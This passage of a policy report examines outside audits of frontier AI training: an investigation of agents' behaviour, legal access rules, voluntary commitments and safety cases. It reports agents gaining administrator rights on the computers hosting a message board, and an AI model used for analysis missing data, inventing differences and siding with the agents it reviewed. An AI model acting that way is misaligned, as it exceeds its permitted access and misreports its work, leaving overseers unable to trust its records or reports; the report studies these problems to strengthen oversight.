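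The earlier checks on training records mostly guard against a dishonest developer. In this case, the developer could have given the auditor false entries in good faith. A commitment wouldn't have helped, because it would only have preserved the false entries. It does help to have a second log that the agent can't write to, such as the supplier's own list of orders.

Even a separate log may not be safe if the agent gains enough control. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that hosted the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't change the board much, but they can't rule it out.

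### What the investigators couldn't establish

OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI has said that its agents had used such message boards in training since May, but the investigation didn't cover this. The investigators read records of agents taking a test. They didn't examine the reward code or replay any training, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction.

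The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It missed a large amount of data when it prepared one figure, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. An auditor in this position should at least have another company's model repeat part of the analysis.

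OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. In return, the report opens with a statement on any important removals not explained in the text, and that statement reports none.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because the investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models. The criticism seems most justified for the scope of the investigation, since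 the agreement left out the questions about training that matter most for preventing a repeat.

### What the law requires

By October 2026, several laws covered outside checks on AI developers, but they differ in whether an outsider gets to see anything:

| Law | Outside inspection | Code and training records | Does fine-tuning create a new duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or its experts may evaluate a model | Source code explicitly included, plus documents about training | For a company that modifies another's model, only above a compute threshold |
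| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of large developers from 2028 | Neither named, but the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" | A new public report if the model is "substantially modified" |
| New York RAISE Act | No mandatory audit | No right of access for auditors | Much as in Illinois |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Neither named | No |
| California AB 1405 | None required, but auditors must register from 2029 | Rules for auditors, not for their access | No |

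The AI Act gives the most explicit access to code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets it demand the developer's documentation, which has to describe the training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for. If that isn't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't explicitly mention checkpoints or rollouts, but the Commission can ask for any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to use these investigative powers, so a developer may never face such an evaluation.

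Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original developer trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model, and the developer must keep the documentation up to date.

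The purchasing agent would be far below that threshold. Suppose its developer started with another company's model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the original training took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the million rollouts averaged 3,200 tokens, the updates took about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$. Even if generating the rollouts took another 4.5 times that, the total would be only about 0.1% of the original. The amount of computation is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects safety, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

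According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois has the first law in the United States that requires third-party audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result.

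The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework, a public document about how it manages catastrophic risks. Whether the auditor sees any reward code could depend on what the developer has promised. If the developer states in the framework that no grader receives the chain of thought, the auditor can reasonably argue that checking this requires the reward code and a sample of the graders' inputs. That argument is much weaker if the framework doesn't mention graders.

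A developer has to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Fifty fine-tuning updates that make an agent less likely to check with a human might not count as substantial. The annual audit could still cover how the developer applied its criteria.

New York and California require less than Illinois. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as broadly similar to theirs apart from its audit requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that neither the New York law nor the Illinois one lets private citizens sue, so a customer misled about a model couldn't take the developer to court under either law.

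California's two new laws set rules for audits but don't require any. According to the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. A developer might still want to, because a court can consider such an audit in a lawsuit over harm, although the audit doesn't decide the case. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 the other law allows only registered auditors to offer audits of compliance with state law, and bars them from accepting a job with a company they are auditing.

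More audit laws may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would require large developers to hire licensed verification organisations, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. For now, a company like the purchasing agent's developer is probably too small for the Illinois audit requirement to apply, so customers who want an audit would have to require one in their contracts.

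### Voluntary commitments of September 2026

Developers have also made promises that go beyond these laws. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match this. On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

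An embedded evaluator could do some things that a visitor can't. Someone has to confirm that the developer has sealed a training record before the audit's random numbers appear, which is easy for a person who is there every day. An embedded evaluator could also read what the graders receive during a run, so an error in the reward code would affect fewer updates. This assumes that evaluators may see reward code and rollouts and may publish their findings.

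OpenAI's proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers the period before a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already applied the idea to training. It held that developers should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

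In such a case for the purchasing agent, the developer might claim that no grader will receive the chain of thought. The developer could support this claim with the reward code, a commitment to that code, and a test in which changing only the reasoning leaves the scores unchanged. Before the run, the auditor can check only this evidence, because no training record exists yet. The case should therefore also specify what the developer will record and which findings would stop the run. After the run, the auditor can compare the record with the case.

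As far as public sources show, by early October 2026 no embedded evaluator had published findings and no developer had published a completed safety case for a frontier training run, which isn't surprising after a few weeks.

### Developers' objections

The most obvious objection to sharing transcripts with outside auditors is that transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details from the METR report. Even so, the investigators read over a thousand unredacted transcripts on site, and OpenAI controlled what information they could take away. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but the public has to trust the investigators about anything they can't publish. Proofs and locked-room computers could reduce the need for that trust when a claim is precise enough for a program to check.

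Developers also worry about security, because each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of a leak. The Illinois law addresses this by letting the developer restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials, and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. These restrictions make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The developer could at least keep digests of all the files the auditor saw, so that a later auditor can confirm that the files are the same.

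The METR investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript, not counting salaries or the time of OpenAI's staff. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, draws attention to this expense, which OpenAI covered. An independent auditor without such funding would need a large budget. But $400,000 is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois audit becomes mandatory, and most agents' transcripts are much shorter than those in the METR investigation.

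Delay matters more for some checks than for others. Six weeks passed between the attack and the METR report, and a company that updates its agent every week couldn't wait that long each time. The Illinois audit is annual and doesn't have to precede a release, so it shouldn't delay one. A safety case before training could delay a release if an outsider has to approve it. Developers can shorten the wait by keeping good records from the beginning. The METR investigators had to work out when each action happened because the transcripts lacked timestamps.

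Another objection came up at a hearing on AB 1405, a California bill to create a registry of AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal's summary, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry would lead to audits of questionable quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill, arguing that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. The Chamber has a point about broad judgements, such as whether a model is safe. Its objection is less convincing for narrow claims such as "no reward in this run exceeded 1", which hardly need a professional standard.

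METR wants independent investigations to become routine, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR proposes that developers log all incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious in depth, including how the agents' motives arose from training. Ideally, independent researchers would do or at least review this work. That would give outsiders a reason to look at the training records that the Hugging Face investigation left out.

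### Has an outsider replayed a frontier training run?

As far as public sources show, no frontier developer has let an outsider replay or recompute any part of a training run. The nearest public example is Open-1B, whose training anyone can replay, but it is a small research model that its developer built for this purpose. At the frontier, outsiders have tested finished models and read records of agents at work.

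None of the laws described here explicitly requires a replay of training. From 2028 on, an Illinois auditor could request one as "reasonably necessary", but the developer could answer that its training software isn't bitwise reproducible. An auditor who wants an exact replay would therefore have to agree on it with the developer before training starts. Recomputing rewards from saved rollouts is a more realistic request because it needs only the reward code and a good record. It also takes little computing power if the rewards depend only on code.
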